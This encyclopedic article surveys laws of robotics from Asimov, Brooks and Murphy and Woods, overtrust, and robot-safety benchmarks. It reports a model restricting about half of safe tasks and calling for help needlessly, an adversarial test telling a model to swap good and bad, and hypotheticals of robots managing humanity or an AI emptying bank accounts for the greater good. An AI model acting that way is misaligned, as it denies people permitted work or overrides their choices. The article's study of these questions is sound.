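# Laws and principles for deploying robots safely, and the problem of overtrust in what robots can do

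## What a law of robotics is and whom it binds

A law of robotics is one of a short set of rules about how robots should behave around people, or about how people should build, sell and use robots. The phrase comes from fiction. In March 1942 the American writer Isaac Asimov published a story containing three such laws, all of them instructions to robots. Engineers, lawyers and governments have since written other sets, and most of these apply to people, including the company that designs a robot, the hospital or warehouse that uses it, and sometimes the person standing beside it. Several are meant to stop people from believing that a robot can do more than it can.

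Such rules now have many robots to cover. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, counted a record 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025. Suppliers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots that year, 24% more than the year before, according to IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026). Many of the service robots carry goods, guide visitors or clean floors, often among passersby who never chose to deal with a robot.

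### What counts as a robot

The usual technical definition comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that travels, handles things or positions them. "Actuated" means it has motors or some other source of motion. Autonomy is the range of situations in which a robot chooses its actions without a person's input. ISO treats autonomy as a matter of degree, which engineers can judge by how good the machine's decisions are and how little it depends on people.

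The definition covers machines with little else in common. A factory arm is an industrial robot, which ISO defines as a reprogrammable manipulator with three or more axes of movement. A floor cleaner is a service robot, which does useful tasks for people or equipment outside that industrial role. A driverless car also fits the definition because it senses the road and decides what to do as it travels, although most people would think of it first as a car. The draft revision of ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025) defines a humanoid as a robot with a body, head and limbs that looks and moves like a human.

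Remote control makes it hard to define what counts as a robot. ISO classes a manipulator that a person operates from a distance as a "robotic device" rather than a robot, but the draft allows a mobile robot to have remote control in addition to its own autonomous operation. Humanoids are hard to classify under these definitions. Companies sold about 7,000 full-size ones (taller than 140 cm) in 2025, and most current uses are specialised and often need teleoperation, meaning control by a person at a distance, according to the IFR release in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The same machine might cross a room by itself and then fold a shirt with an operator moving its hands, and an observer would have trouble telling which action was autonomous.

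### Demonstration and deployment

Deployment means putting a robot to work among customers or the public, without its developers there to help it. Rodney Brooks, an Australian roboticist who taught for many years at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and co-founded iRobot, the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, repeatedly contrasts deployment with laboratory demonstrations in his writing. *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics* describes a demonstration as supported by a crowd of graduate students who have worked hard on an idea, want to show that it is plausible, and will do whatever it takes to get the robot through the next few minutes. They also eagerly tell visitors what they have developed and what could come next. A deployed robot has only the customer, or the customer's employee or relative, who wants the floor clean.

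Video makes it even harder to judge from a demonstration how well a robot will work in use. Brooks complains that viewers of a robot video rarely learn how many takes it needed or how general the solution is, and that some videos show a robot under remote control or run at many times the real speed. A single success still shows that a task is possible, which is what the researcher wanted to know, but a buyer wants to know whether the robot will succeed on the thousandth attempt, in a different building, with a chair in the way.

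Driverless cars show how far apart the stages can be. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a motorway outside Munich. He first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's driverless taxis in 2012. By August 2026, when he wrote the essay, Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco and led the American market. Yet his ride the night before had ended somewhere other than his house, after more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support. Brooks also uses this history to distinguish pleasing the first few dozen customers from working at scale, which he calls "orders of magnitude harder".

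The taxi also shows that "without its developers there" should be read loosely. Nobody from the company sits in the car, but staff elsewhere can help when it gets stuck. Many deployed robots have similar remote help, though they lack a person on the spot who knows how the machine works and can fix it.

### Two sets of three laws

Asimov worked out his laws in 1940 with the science fiction writer and editor John W. Campbell, according to Clarke's *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), a study of what Asimov's stories imply for real information technology. The laws appeared in "Runaround", in the March 1942 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*, and Norman gives their text in *Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics + the Zeroth Law*. Brooks published his own three laws in 2024 in honour of Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, the two science fiction writers he had read as a boy.

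| | Asimov, 1942 | Brooks, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| First law | A robot may not injure a human being, or by inaction let one "come to harm". | A robot's appearance "makes a promise" about what it can do and how clever it is. The robot has to keep that promise, or slightly exceed it, or people will not accept it. |
| Second law | A robot must obey human orders, except where an order conflicts with the First Law. | Robots that share a space with people "must not take away from people's agency", above all when the robots are failing, as they sometimes will. |
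| Third law | A robot must protect its own existence, except where this conflicts with the first two laws. | A robot technology needs "10+ years of steady improvement" after the laboratory demonstration before it is cheap, and well enough understood, to succeed 99.9% of the time. Each further ten years adds another nine. |

Asimov's three laws are ranked, so a robot must put human safety before obedience and obedience before its own survival. In later fiction he added a "Zeroth Law" above all three, which forbids a robot to harm humanity as a whole. The robots in the stories cannot decide to disobey, because their makers have built the laws into the circuits of their "positronic brains". As Clarke points out, the laws were mainly a literary device, and Asimov welcomed their ambiguities because they kept giving him plots about laws that go wrong.

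Brooks's laws are observations about which robots succeed. He doesn't rank them, and they aren't programmed into robots. He uses "the promise of appearance" to mean the expectations that a robot's shape gives a buyer. A Roomba, for example, is a flat disc that does not look able to climb stairs, and it cannot. He uses "agency" to mean people's ability to do what they need to do. A hospital robot that waits directly in front of the lift doors reduces the agency of everyone else who wants to use the lift. "Another nine" means one more nine in the success rate. He reckons that a technology that reaches 99.9% after ten years would reach 99.99% after twenty, which is one failure in 10,000 attempts instead of one in 1,000.

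Brooks has experience in both research and business. He became director of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1997, and besides iRobot he co-founded Rethink Robotics, which made factory robots, and Robust.AI, which makes carts for warehouses and factories. In *3 Laws of Robotics*, a short version of the laws on Robust.AI's website, he writes that his companies have sold more than 50 million robots. He says the laws had guided him implicitly for years, and that he wrote them down while thinking about how to get from tens of millions of robots to hundreds of millions. He used the same wording in his slides for a September 2025 talk, *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale* (Brooks, 2025).

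Brooks's laws are therefore partly commercial advice, and he is open about it. He wrote them for a world in which people pay for robots and want a return on the money. If a robot breaks the first law, the disappointed customer does not buy again. Injury, the first thing Asimov's robots have to avoid, does not appear in any of the three laws. A robot that hurt people would presumably also fail Brooks's test of acceptance, but the test is whether customers and the people around the robot will put up with it.

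### Whom a rule binds

The two lists also differ in whom their rules bind. The main possibilities are the robot, the people who build and deploy it, and its users.

The stop button on most robots can illustrate rules for the robot, its builder and its user. "Halt when someone presses the button" is a rule for the robot. "Fit a button that a bystander can reach" is a rule for the builder. "Press the button if the arm moves while someone is inside the fence" is a rule for the user, or more exactly for the operator, ISO's term for the person whose job is to start, monitor and stop the machine. All three rules could apply at once in the same factory, and breaking any of them could lead to an accident. Brooks writes that if a customer ever feels the need to press the button, the people who built and sold the robot have failed.

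The grammatical subject of a rule does not reliably show whom the rule binds. Asimov's First Law has a robot as its subject and does bind the robot, which in the stories must itself recognise a human being, foresee harm and act. Brooks's second law also has robots as its subject, but no robot on the market could follow it as an instruction. The people who can comply are the designer who decides where the robot waits for the lift and the hospital manager who decides whether it runs during the emergency shift. Brooks's third law is a forecast, more a rule of thumb about how fast an industry moves than a command. It becomes advice only when an investor or a product manager plans around it.

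Some authors specify whom their laws bind. Robin Murphy and David Woods, for example, rewrote Asimov's laws in 2009 as duties of the humans who develop and deploy robots.

Whoever a rule binds must be able to follow it. A rule for robots assumes that the robot can tell a person from an object, while a rule for builders has to cover places and users that the builder will never see. A rule for users works only if they read it, remember it and are paying attention when it applies. The choice of whom to bind also affects who answers for a failure, because nobody can fine a robot.

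### Principles, standards and statutes

Rules addressed to the same audience can still differ in how binding they are. A principle is general advice that anyone can publish, and following it is voluntary. Brooks's laws and Murphy and Woods's laws are both principles in this sense, although they are called laws. The only penalty for ignoring them is the practical consequences. Brooks, for example, expects that robots which do not respect people will "end up undeployed".

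A standard is a detailed technical document that experts have agreed on. ISO is a federation of national standards bodies, and any member interested in a subject may send people to the committee that deals with it. The committee for robots is ISO/TC 299. Its work is slow and public. Its 2021 vocabulary replaced one from 2012, and the draft of the next version, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary*, has gone to the member bodies for enquiry, the stage at which they comment and vote. Standards are voluntary, as stated in the foreword to the vocabulary, so a manufacturer may ignore one, though a large customer may then refuse to buy.

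A statute is binding law passed by a legislature. Regulators and courts enforce it with fines, bans on sale or orders to pay compensation. Statutes tend to contain little engineering detail, so they often refer to standards. A statute might require only that a machine be safe to work beside, and add that a machine meeting a particular standard counts as safe unless someone shows otherwise. The standard is still formally voluntary, but a manufacturer who doesn't follow it has to prove safety some other way, which can be expensive.

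For a stop button, the principle would be that people should always be able to halt a robot. The standard would specify how the button works, what it cuts off and how quickly the machine must stop. The statute would make it an offence to sell the machine without an adequate means of stopping it. Asimov's laws belong to none of these classes. In his stories they are closer to a part of the machine, like a fuse, and they have no force outside the fiction.

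### Overtrust

Overtrust means relying on a robot more than its ability warrants. If a car has kept its lane for an hour on an empty motorway and its driver picks up a phone as roadworks come into view, the driver is overtrusting the car. Calibrated trust rises and falls with how well the robot performs in each situation, so a driver with calibrated trust would watch more closely at the roadworks than on the empty stretch.

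Brooks argues in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* that when an AI system performs a task, observers immediately estimate its competence at tasks that seem related, and that this estimate is usually "wildly overinflated". The inference is fair with a person, since someone who can fold a shirt can probably also hang it up. But a robot that folds shirts may be able to do nothing else, and if an operator was guiding its hands, it may not even be able to fold shirts on its own. This explanation of overtrust is a practitioner's generalisation, though researchers have also studied the problem in experiments.

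A rule against overtrust can bind a robot's designers rather than the person who overtrusts it, such as the driver with the phone. *Three Laws of Robot Design*, by a colleague of Brooks's at Robust.AI, puts the duty on designers, whose first task is to set proper expectations and then meet them. The paper's reason is that people compare robots with science fiction characters and so expect a real one to do almost anything a person can.

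## Asimov's laws as rules for the robot itself

A robot would need considerable understanding to obey Asimov's laws. It would have to recognise people, foresee harm, notice harm it could prevent, tell an order from a passing remark, and decide what to do when two laws conflict. Roger Clarke read Asimov's stories as tests of a design and sorted the failures by cause. Most of the failures come from one of these requirements.

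### People, harm and orders

The First Law protects human beings, so the robot needs some description of one. Clarke points out that a designer could base the description on height, skin colour or accent, and whoever picks it decides who gets protection. In Asimov's novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), the robots realise that their makers can change the effect of the First Law without changing its wording, by redefining "human". In a short story, two robots agree to obey whichever human is fittest in mind, character and knowledge. They stop caring about bodily shape, and each concludes that the other is the fittest human around. Real machines are open to the same manipulation. A camera system learns to detect people from examples, and the engineers who choose the examples determine what it will detect as a person, perhaps without noticing.

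Harm is harder to define. It can be psychological, and one of Asimov's robots reads minds and tells people what they want to hear because the truth would hurt them. Harm is also usually a matter of probability. In the first robot story, Robbie snatches a girl out of the way of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her, which is plainly the right choice. But the First Law provides no way to weigh a likely bruise for one person against an unlikely death for another, and Clarke found the stories inconsistent about it. A robot may also cause harm unknowingly. In one plot, a robot adds a chemical to a glass of milk and a second robot, unaware of this, serves the milk and poisons someone. A character in *The Naked Sun* complains that the First Law really covers only what a robot does "to its knowledge".

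The law also forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. In one story, robots keep rescuing workers from the short and fairly harmless exposure to gamma rays that their job involves. The managers obtain robots without the inaction clause, which creates a worse problem. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight over someone, knowing that it was quick enough to catch it, and then choose not to. Keeping the clause causes problems too, because it has no obvious limit. A robot vacuuming a flat is arguably allowing harm to everyone it could be helping elsewhere. Deciding also takes time, and Clarke asks whether a robot should act at once to protect someone or wait for more data, which might reveal a better plan or another person in greater danger.

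Orders depend on interpretation too. One of Asimov's robots, told to pull a bar towards it "firmly", uses a robot's idea of firmness, bends the bar and ruins an experiment. The Second Law also doesn't specify whose orders count. Clarke notes that it gives the robot's owner no special standing, so anybody else may countermand the owner's instructions, which he finds admirably egalitarian. In a hospital, any visitor could send the medicine cart to another floor. Asimov also does not seem to have considered whether a robot told to wait still follows the laws. If it doesn't, a burglar could disable a robot guard by telling it to stand by.

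### The deadlock in "Runaround"

"Runaround", the 1942 story that introduced the laws, is about how they rank against each other. Nautilus' *Isaac Asimov Showed Us How to Avoid the AI Apocalypse* (2026) retells the plot, in which engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium they need to restore their life support. Speedy circles the selenium pool as if drunk, because something dangerous there brings its order into conflict with the Third Law, which requires a robot to protect itself. The order would normally take priority, but the engineers gave it without much force, and Speedy's makers had strengthened the Third Law because the robot was expensive.

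A simple model shows why the robot ends up on a circle. Let *r* be its distance from the danger. The order pulls it inwards with a constant strength *w*. Self-protection pushes it outwards with strength *k*/*r*, where *k* stands for how dangerous the place is, so the push doubles each time the distance halves. The two balance when

*k*/*r* = *w*, which gives *r* = *k*/*w*.

With *k* = 100 and *w* = 5, in arbitrary units, the robot stops approaching at 20 metres. If the engineers repeat the order twice as forcefully, *w* becomes 10 and the distance falls to 10 metres, so the robot circles closer but still does not reach the selenium. If the selenium lies 2 metres from the danger, the robot will reach it only when *w* is at least 50, ten times the strength of the original order. Greater danger widens the circle, and doubling *k* doubles its radius.

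The balance is also stable. If the robot strays inside the circle, the stronger push drives it back out, and if it strays outside, the stronger pull draws it back in. But the two forces fix only its distance from the pool, not its position on the circle, so it can keep circling.

Clarke suggests that a robot should be able to recognise a deadlock and break it. It could choose an option arbitrarily, or it could change something small, such as moving a short distance in any direction, and then reconsider. In this model the small move would fail because the robot would drift back to the circle. It would have to pick one law and stick with it, as robots do in Asimov's later novels. Choosing arbitrarily also resolves deadlocks within one law, such as when two people are in equal danger and the robot can save only one.

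Under a strict reading of the laws, Speedy should not have got stuck. The Second Law outranks the Third, so even a weak order should send the robot into the pool. But Asimov's robots weigh the laws against each other, with "potentials" in their brains that vary with the situation, and this makes a deadlock possible. The weighing is useful because a robot that ranked the laws strictly would destroy itself at anyone's idle request. In the later novels, robots do question an order to self-destruct. The designer therefore has to choose between a strict ranking that sometimes gives absurd results and a flexible one that can leave the robot stuck.

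In the end one of the men deliberately puts himself in danger. This triggers the First Law, which far outweighs the two balanced forces, and Speedy comes to the rescue. It would be a poor recovery procedure for a real robot, since somebody has to risk their life to restart it.

### The Zeroth Law

Asimov later saw that the First Law, read strictly, requires a robot to protect a single person even if this endangers everyone else. He hinted at a remedy in 1950 and supplied it in *Robots and Empire* with the Zeroth Law, which puts humanity as a whole above any individual.

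In the novel, a robot formulates the new law, and a human roboticist immediately objects that an injury to humanity is harder to identify than an injury to a person. The robot has to reason about vague groups and remote probabilities instead of one individual and a visible danger. Nautilus calls the law a doomsday clause because a robot could use it to justify local atrocities for the greater good. Clarke worries about a less violent outcome, in which the robots adopt the law because they think they are the best judges, then begin to manage people for the people's own good, and human history becomes placid and dull. This can happen without anyone programming the robots to rebel, because they have a very general goal and great confidence in their own forecasts.

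### Clarke's missing laws

Clarke tried to improve the drafting of the laws by writing down the rules that Asimov's stories take for granted. One forbids a robot to act unless its actions are subject to the laws. Another bars robots from helping to design or build a robot that is not subject to them. A third requires a robot to do the job it was programmed for, since otherwise its owner would have to keep giving it orders. Robots supervised by another robot also need rules about obeying and protecting it.

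The original set was attractive because anyone could understand it in half a minute. Each addition makes sense, but together they remove that advantage, and they leave "harm" and "human" as vague as before. Clarke expected that a serious attempt to agree on such laws would be a political process and would probably produce a document full of generalities that nobody could program. He thought some of the weaknesses were probably inherent in any set of laws for robots.

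Clarke also asked how anyone would check that a robot complies. An owner would need to know that the laws were really in the machine, that nobody had tampered with them, and that they still worked after damage or with poor data. Asimov's fictional manufacturer only leases its robots and withdraws them within 25 years, so faulty old models do not accumulate. Real products stay in use, and Clarke observes that modifying old software reliably is much harder than writing new software. If a society's values change, the old ones may be scattered throughout a robot's programming, with no single place to edit them.

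### Which objections depend on the state of AI

In 2009, Murphy and Woods objected that Asimov's laws assume "functional morality", meaning that the robot itself has enough understanding and independence to make moral decisions. They based their replacement laws instead on operational morality, which connects what a robot does to the decisions of the people who make, buy and deploy it.

Some of their case rested on what robots could not do in 2009. Robots could not reliably recognise people, and many relied on indirect cues such as heat and movement. They also could not follow open-ended conversation, which made the Second Law impractical. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) repeats a simpler complaint that roboticists had about the laws: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?"

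AI has since greatly weakened these objections. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave a language model a list of written rules and a live video feed. A user asked it to use the tool on the left on whatever was on the chopping board. The model allowed this when the board held a banana. When a hand was there instead, the model identified the tool as a knife, cited its rule against harming living things and suggested removing the hand. In 2009, achieving this would have required a research programme. The model was not dependable, though. In another trial, it refused to let the user cut a banana because it classed the fruit as fragile.

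Asimov's laws would have other problems even if a robot could see and hear perfectly. The First Law makes the robot the only party responsible for safety. After an accident, however, people look for whoever set the machine up badly or failed to stop it, and the robot is legally a product. Armed forces buy robots to injure people, so some customers would reject the First Law even if engineers could install it. A robot also should not simply obey everyone it meets, since a technician and a passing stranger should not have the same authority over it.

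The Third Law is unusual because much of the technology for it already existed. Since the 1960s, engineers have known how to keep a remotely driven robot from hitting an obstacle or exceeding a speed limit unless the driver overrides the safeguard. According to Murphy and Woods, many expensive robots still lacked this protection in 2009, mainly because it needs extra sensors and customers were too confident that nothing would go wrong.

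### Robot constitutions

Once language models could read rules in English, researchers began giving them lists of rules for robots, called robot constitutions. Engineers place the list in the model's prompt, the text it receives before each request. Google DeepMind used a constitution in 2024 in AutoRT, a system in which a language model directed robots and checked its own plans against the list. The rules covered safety and the limits of the robot's body, among other things. Sermanet and colleagues point out that because the AutoRT team wrote the list by hand, it could not cover the great variety of rare dangerous situations.

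Sermanet and colleagues therefore had a model generate rules from examples. They started with ordinary photographs of homes and offices, had AI tools add a hazard such as a chainsaw or a small child, and asked for rules that would prevent an accident. To test the results they built the ASIMOV benchmark, which concerns "semantic safety". This goes beyond avoiding collisions to hazards that depend on what things are and mean, such as a soft toy on a hot stove. Some of the questions come from American hospital records of injuries, and others are moral dilemmas partly inspired by "Runaround". The evaluation set has 2,273 instructions, 1,140 of them with human labels. The model has to judge whether each instruction is acceptable, and its score is the share of judgements that match people's.

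They also tried Asimov's own Three Laws as a prompt. The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model of the time. For the right-hand column, the researchers told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, while still obeying any constitution it had.

| Rules given to the model | Agreement with people | Agreement when told to swap good and bad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
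| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

In ordinary use, Asimov's laws raised the score by 1.5 percentage points, or three answers in 200. Even that comparison is imperfect because the question also changed. With a constitution, the model was asked whether an instruction broke the rules, which is clearer than asking whether it was undesirable. On the hospital injury questions alone, the laws lowered Gemini's score from 89.7% to 87.6% and raised that of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo from 90.6% to 92.0%. The three words "Do no harm" scored 86.3% on the full benchmark, slightly more than Asimov's 61 words. The model seems to rely mostly on its own sense of what is harmful, which a short rule merely points to. Sermanet and colleagues interpret the good scores of very short constitutions the same way.

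The right-hand column gives stronger support for written rules. If someone has corrupted the model's judgement, a specific rule such as "do not leave the fenced area" still has a clear meaning, while "do no harm" depends on that corrupted judgement. But sets of specific rules are long. The best constitution in the table is about 298,000 characters long, which is slow for a robot to process and more than most supervisors would read.

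The researchers also automated Clarke's exercise of patching the laws. A model invents a case in which a rule gives a bad result, then amends the rule to handle it. For example, a robot that may never injure a human being might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, so the amended First Law requires it to minimise harm. Five rounds of amendment improved one generated list from 68.7% to 80.6%, averaged over the ordinary and swapped conditions. Asimov's laws fell from 75.1% to 67.7% after ten rounds.

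All these figures measure judgements about instructions. A model can correctly flag leaving a stove on as unsafe and still control an arm that knocks a pan over. Sermanet and colleagues say that a constitution alone is not enough and that their constitutions are for research only, not for deployments that need safety guarantees.

### Acting in time, and handing over

The First Law's inaction clause needs a different kind of test, because the robot has to step in before the harm happens. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, built one for a second version of the benchmark. They generated 287 short videos, some of which turn from safe to dangerous, and asked people to mark the last moment at which a humanoid could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed that moment by 0.75 seconds on average and came within half a second in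 56% of the videos. That is impressive for a general-purpose model but slow for a kitchen, where a knife falling from the worktop reaches the floor in under half a second.

The leading models of September 2025 identified the likely type of injury in 92.3% of written scenarios. They did worse on video, and worse again when they had to respect the limits of a particular body. When given a rule such as a maximum load of 20 kg and asked to point to objects in a picture that the robot could handle, they pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Extra training on 200 examples brought a Google robotics model's error rate below those of all its competitors, so this weakness may be fairly easy to reduce.

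Newer models are better at refusing harmful orders but still poor at deciding what to do instead. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) tested sixteen models on 1,632 tasks. In each task, the model sees one image or a sequence of images and must choose whether to go ahead, go ahead with precautions, refuse or ask a question. In the sequences, it can also recover from a mistake or call a person. To score, it has to choose correctly, identify the risk and propose a workable next step. Claude Opus 5.5 came first, with 56.1% on single images and 61.5% on sequences.

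It never went ahead with a task that the researchers had marked as harmful, but it restricted 49.2% of the single-image tasks that it could safely have carried out as asked. In Asimov's terms, it kept the First Law by repeatedly breaking the Second. This excessive caution matters because customers will bypass the rules of a robot that restricts about half of their safe requests, or stop using it.

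The hardest decision was when to hand over to a person. Claude Opus 5.5 called for help in 22.2% of the sequences in which the robot could have recovered by itself. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a smaller open model, tried to carry on alone in 84.9% of the cases that needed a person. Cui and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model on 40,000 safety examples. It no longer attempted recovery when it should have called someone, but its needless calls for help rose from 7.1% to 55.6%. The training mostly made the model call for help more readily, and did not make it much better at telling when help was needed.

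Cui and colleagues used generated images because staging real accidents would be dangerous, and no robot moved. Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions directly into movements without necessarily stating a checkable judgement. *HazardArena* (2026) tests such models on pairs of scenes, one safe and one unsafe, that require the same movements, so that a robot that stops because it is clumsy is not counted as cautious. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) runs related tests on eight of these models and covers both cluttered surroundings and the meaning of instructions.

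Developers don't yet treat good benchmark results as permission to rely on a model. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes this robotics model as the company's safest and reports significant gains in following safety instructions. But in the model card published on 30 July, Google DeepMind (2026) tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work, including in healthcare and transport.

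### The revival of 2026

On 15 September 2026, during a public argument about whether AI might destroy humanity, the technology investor Tyler Winklevoss wrote, "The frontier labs can hardcode Asimov's Laws of Robotics into their models today," and asked what they were waiting for. His post, which Novak (2026) quotes in *Noted Brain Genius Tyler Winklevoss Thinks Isaac Asimov Already Solved the AI*, also said that nobody needs the government to explain how to make AI safe. Alan Finkel proposed three laws for AI, modelled on Asimov's, in the *Guardian*, according to AInauten's *One of science fiction’s greatest writers warned us about a AI*.

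The proposal's weak point is the word "hardcode." Asimov's robots have the laws in their circuits, but a language model has no equivalent place to put them. Its developers can include the laws in the prompt or train the model to follow them, and both methods make violations rarer but not impossible. Sermanet and colleagues had tried putting the laws in the prompt a year and a half earlier and found that it made little difference. Their result gives no reason to expect much from the laws, although they used an older model and asked it about everyday hazards, so it doesn't show how the laws would affect a 2026 model with a chance to cause a catastrophe.

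Novak replied the next day, mainly about the meaning of harm. Most of the AI systems in the September argument have no body. If one of them emptied every bank account in America, it would not physically injure anyone, at least at first, and it might reason that the money would do more good elsewhere. A broader definition of harm could forbid much ordinary business. Novak also compared the proposal to telling a chatbot to "make no mistakes", and noted that "Runaround" is about simple rules going wrong.

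Winklevoss's other argument concerns customers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had barred the American military from using them for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company drop those limits and blacklisted it when it refused. The First Law is much stricter than either limit, so a company that really adopted it would presumably lose the military as a customer too. Winklevoss does not say what should happen then.

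A week later Nautilus set out some alternatives. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, would give a machine the sole aim of satisfying human preferences but leave it uncertain about what they are, so that it has to keep learning from people's behaviour. He admits that this has its own difficulties. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen argued in *Moral Machines* (2009) that fixed rules and learned behaviour both have serious flaws, and recommended combining them. The generated constitutions are an early attempt at something similar. A model derives rules from examples, and people then read them and remove the silly ones, such as a rule against touching door handles without adult supervision. Sermanet and colleagues would let whoever runs the building decide whether to remove even that rule, because it might be sensible in a hospital.

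## Principles for the people who build and deploy robots

Murphy and Woods argue for moving the duty from the robot to people because a robot cannot answer for what it does, and because people trace the harm it causes to whoever built it, instructed it or failed to supervise it. They conclude that rules about robots should bind those people. Most later proposals rely on some version of this argument, but each step needs a qualification.

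### Answering for a robot

Murphy and Woods describe accountability as a cycle. When people make a decision, they know that others may ask them to explain it and that a poor explanation has consequences for them, such as losing a licence, so they take more care. A robot would have to take part in this cycle itself before anyone could hold it responsible.

A robot that runs on a language model can at least offer explanations, as the model in Sermanet and colleagues' knife test did when it cited its rule. But a robot does not suffer for a poor explanation. Its owner may retrain or scrap it, which makes the next accident less likely, but fear of that did not make the robot more careful beforehand. Hedlund and Persson (2024), in *Who Should Obey Asimov's Laws of Robotics?*, also conclude that robots cannot be responsible, but they define responsibility as requiring awareness and control, and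 hold that robots do not understand what they are doing. Whether a machine understands anything is hard to settle, so the argument that robots do not suffer for their failures is safer.

This step also depends on current law. A company has no mind either, yet people can sue it, and Murphy and Woods accept that robots might one day gain a comparable status. In 2016 the European Parliament suggested recognising robots as "electronic persons", with Asimov's laws as guiding principles. According to Hedlund and Persson, the suggestion was heavily criticised and did not return in later European work on AI ethics. A company has money to pay damages and directors to question, but a robot would have these only if somebody supplied them, and that person would in effect be responsible for what the robot did.

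People probably look for a human culprit after an accident, but they may blame the wrong person. Murphy and Woods point out that manufacturers commonly blame human error even when the machine was running by itself. An operator who had two seconds to react may be held responsible for an accident that happened because a manager had decided years earlier not to buy a sensor.

Machines that learn create a further difficulty, which philosophers call the responsibility gap. If a robot's behaviour changes with experience in ways nobody could predict, then arguably nobody controlled it, and nobody seems to be responsible for any injury it causes. Hedlund and Persson discuss a solution by Himmelreich and Köhler, who base responsibility on supervision instead of control. A developer is roughly like a small child's parent. She cannot foresee everything the system will do, but she trains and corrects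 it, so she can be held responsible for the harm it causes. This gives her an incentive to prevent harm, and she is able to act on it. The comparison works best while the developer is still updating the robot. Years after the sale, the developer may have gone bankrupt, and the hospital that owns the robot may be the only party supervising it. A rule based on supervision therefore has to specify who supervises the robot at each stage of its life.

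Even if people are always responsible for robots, a robot may still need rules of its own. A builder might install a robot constitution as one way of meeting their duty. The argument supports only the conclusion that the duty stays with a person, whatever rules the robot has.

Asimov's laws are still too vague to guide developers when they are reworded to bind developers instead of robots. Hedlund and Persson reworded them so that developers must ensure that an algorithm injures nobody and obeys human orders, then applied them to the software that chooses what people see on social media and in search engines. They assumed that showing people very different pictures of the world damages democracy, and that this harms humanity. On these assumptions, the developer must give everyone who makes the same search the same results, even if individual users would be better off with personalised ones.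 The laws also didn't settle whether the algorithm should obey its developer or its user, so Hedlund and Persson had to narrow obedience to "authorised humans".

### Murphy and Woods's three laws

Robin Murphy is an expert on rescue robots, and David Woods on the safety of automation. Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009) announced their laws alongside Asimov's:

1. A human may not deploy a robot unless the whole human-robot work system meets "the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics".
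2. "A robot must respond to humans as appropriate for their roles."
3. A robot must have "sufficient situated autonomy to protect its own existence", provided that control can pass smoothly to others and that this does not conflict with the other two laws.

These laws are based on operational morality, in which the human choices that matter include the assumptions a robot's engineers made, the analyses they ran or skipped, and how much its buyer was willing to spend. Suppose a salesman tells a hospital that a cart will be fine on its ramp, the hospital chooses a version that cannot detect slopes, and the cart rolls down the ramp into a patient as a result. The moral questions are about the salesman's claim and the hospital's purchase, and there is little point in asking whether the cart behaved badly.

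The law on deployment covers the whole work system because a sound machine can be part of an unsafe arrangement. A cart that is safe with a trained porter might be dangerous with a temporary one who doesn't know where the stop button is. Legal compliance is only the minimum. Murphy and Woods praise the makers of medical devices, who had extensively researched how well robots sense scalpel pressure and analysed how the machines might fail. Mobile robot researchers had a worse record, and some groups preferred asking forgiveness to asking permission. In 1995 a team from Carnegie Mellon University set out to drive autonomously from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles without all the necessary permits, and had to stop in Kansas. Murphy and Woods also appeal to researchers' self-interest, arguing that a single accident can end a whole branch of robotics research, even if the operators broke no law.

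Their practical demands are modest:

- The robot should carry an event recorder, like an aircraft's black box, that shows what it was doing when something went wrong. This helps with debugging as well as with accident investigations.
- It should have built-in behaviour for lost signals, such as returning home if the radio link fails or stopping if satellite positioning fails.
- The team should have a formal safety plan, with checklists for emergencies. These need not be long.
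- Developers should build in network and physical security, even while the robot is still under development.

The demand about signals reflects Murphy and Woods's view that designers should plan for surprises. A designer cannot know when a radio link will drop but can be almost certain that it will, so calling the event unpredictable is no excuse. Designers still have to choose the robot's response carefully, because a robot that has lost both its link and its position may be unable to find its way home, and stopping halfway across a road is a bad idea.

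Murphy and Woods also suggest that developers imagine what a panel of experts from the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, would conclude about the safety of their system and the professionalism of their team after an accident. This exercise is useful because the law is vague about what "highest" means. The law works only if other people write good standards, and a new kind of robot may have no professional standards to meet. Read literally, the law could also rule out any robot that is less safe than the safest one available at any price.

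The law on roles replaces Asimov's requirement of obedience. A robot might ignore a hacker, and it might ask for a superior to confirm an order that exceeds the speaker's authority. This prevents any passing visitor from redirecting the medicine cart, which Asimov's Second Law would allow. The robot therefore has to recognise people's roles. A badge reader can identify the staff, but a visitor who has just seen smoke has no badge and may urgently need the cart to move. Murphy and Woods expected that recognising roles would take significant research. It also reduces privacy, since a robot that knows everyone's role collects a lot of information about who is where.

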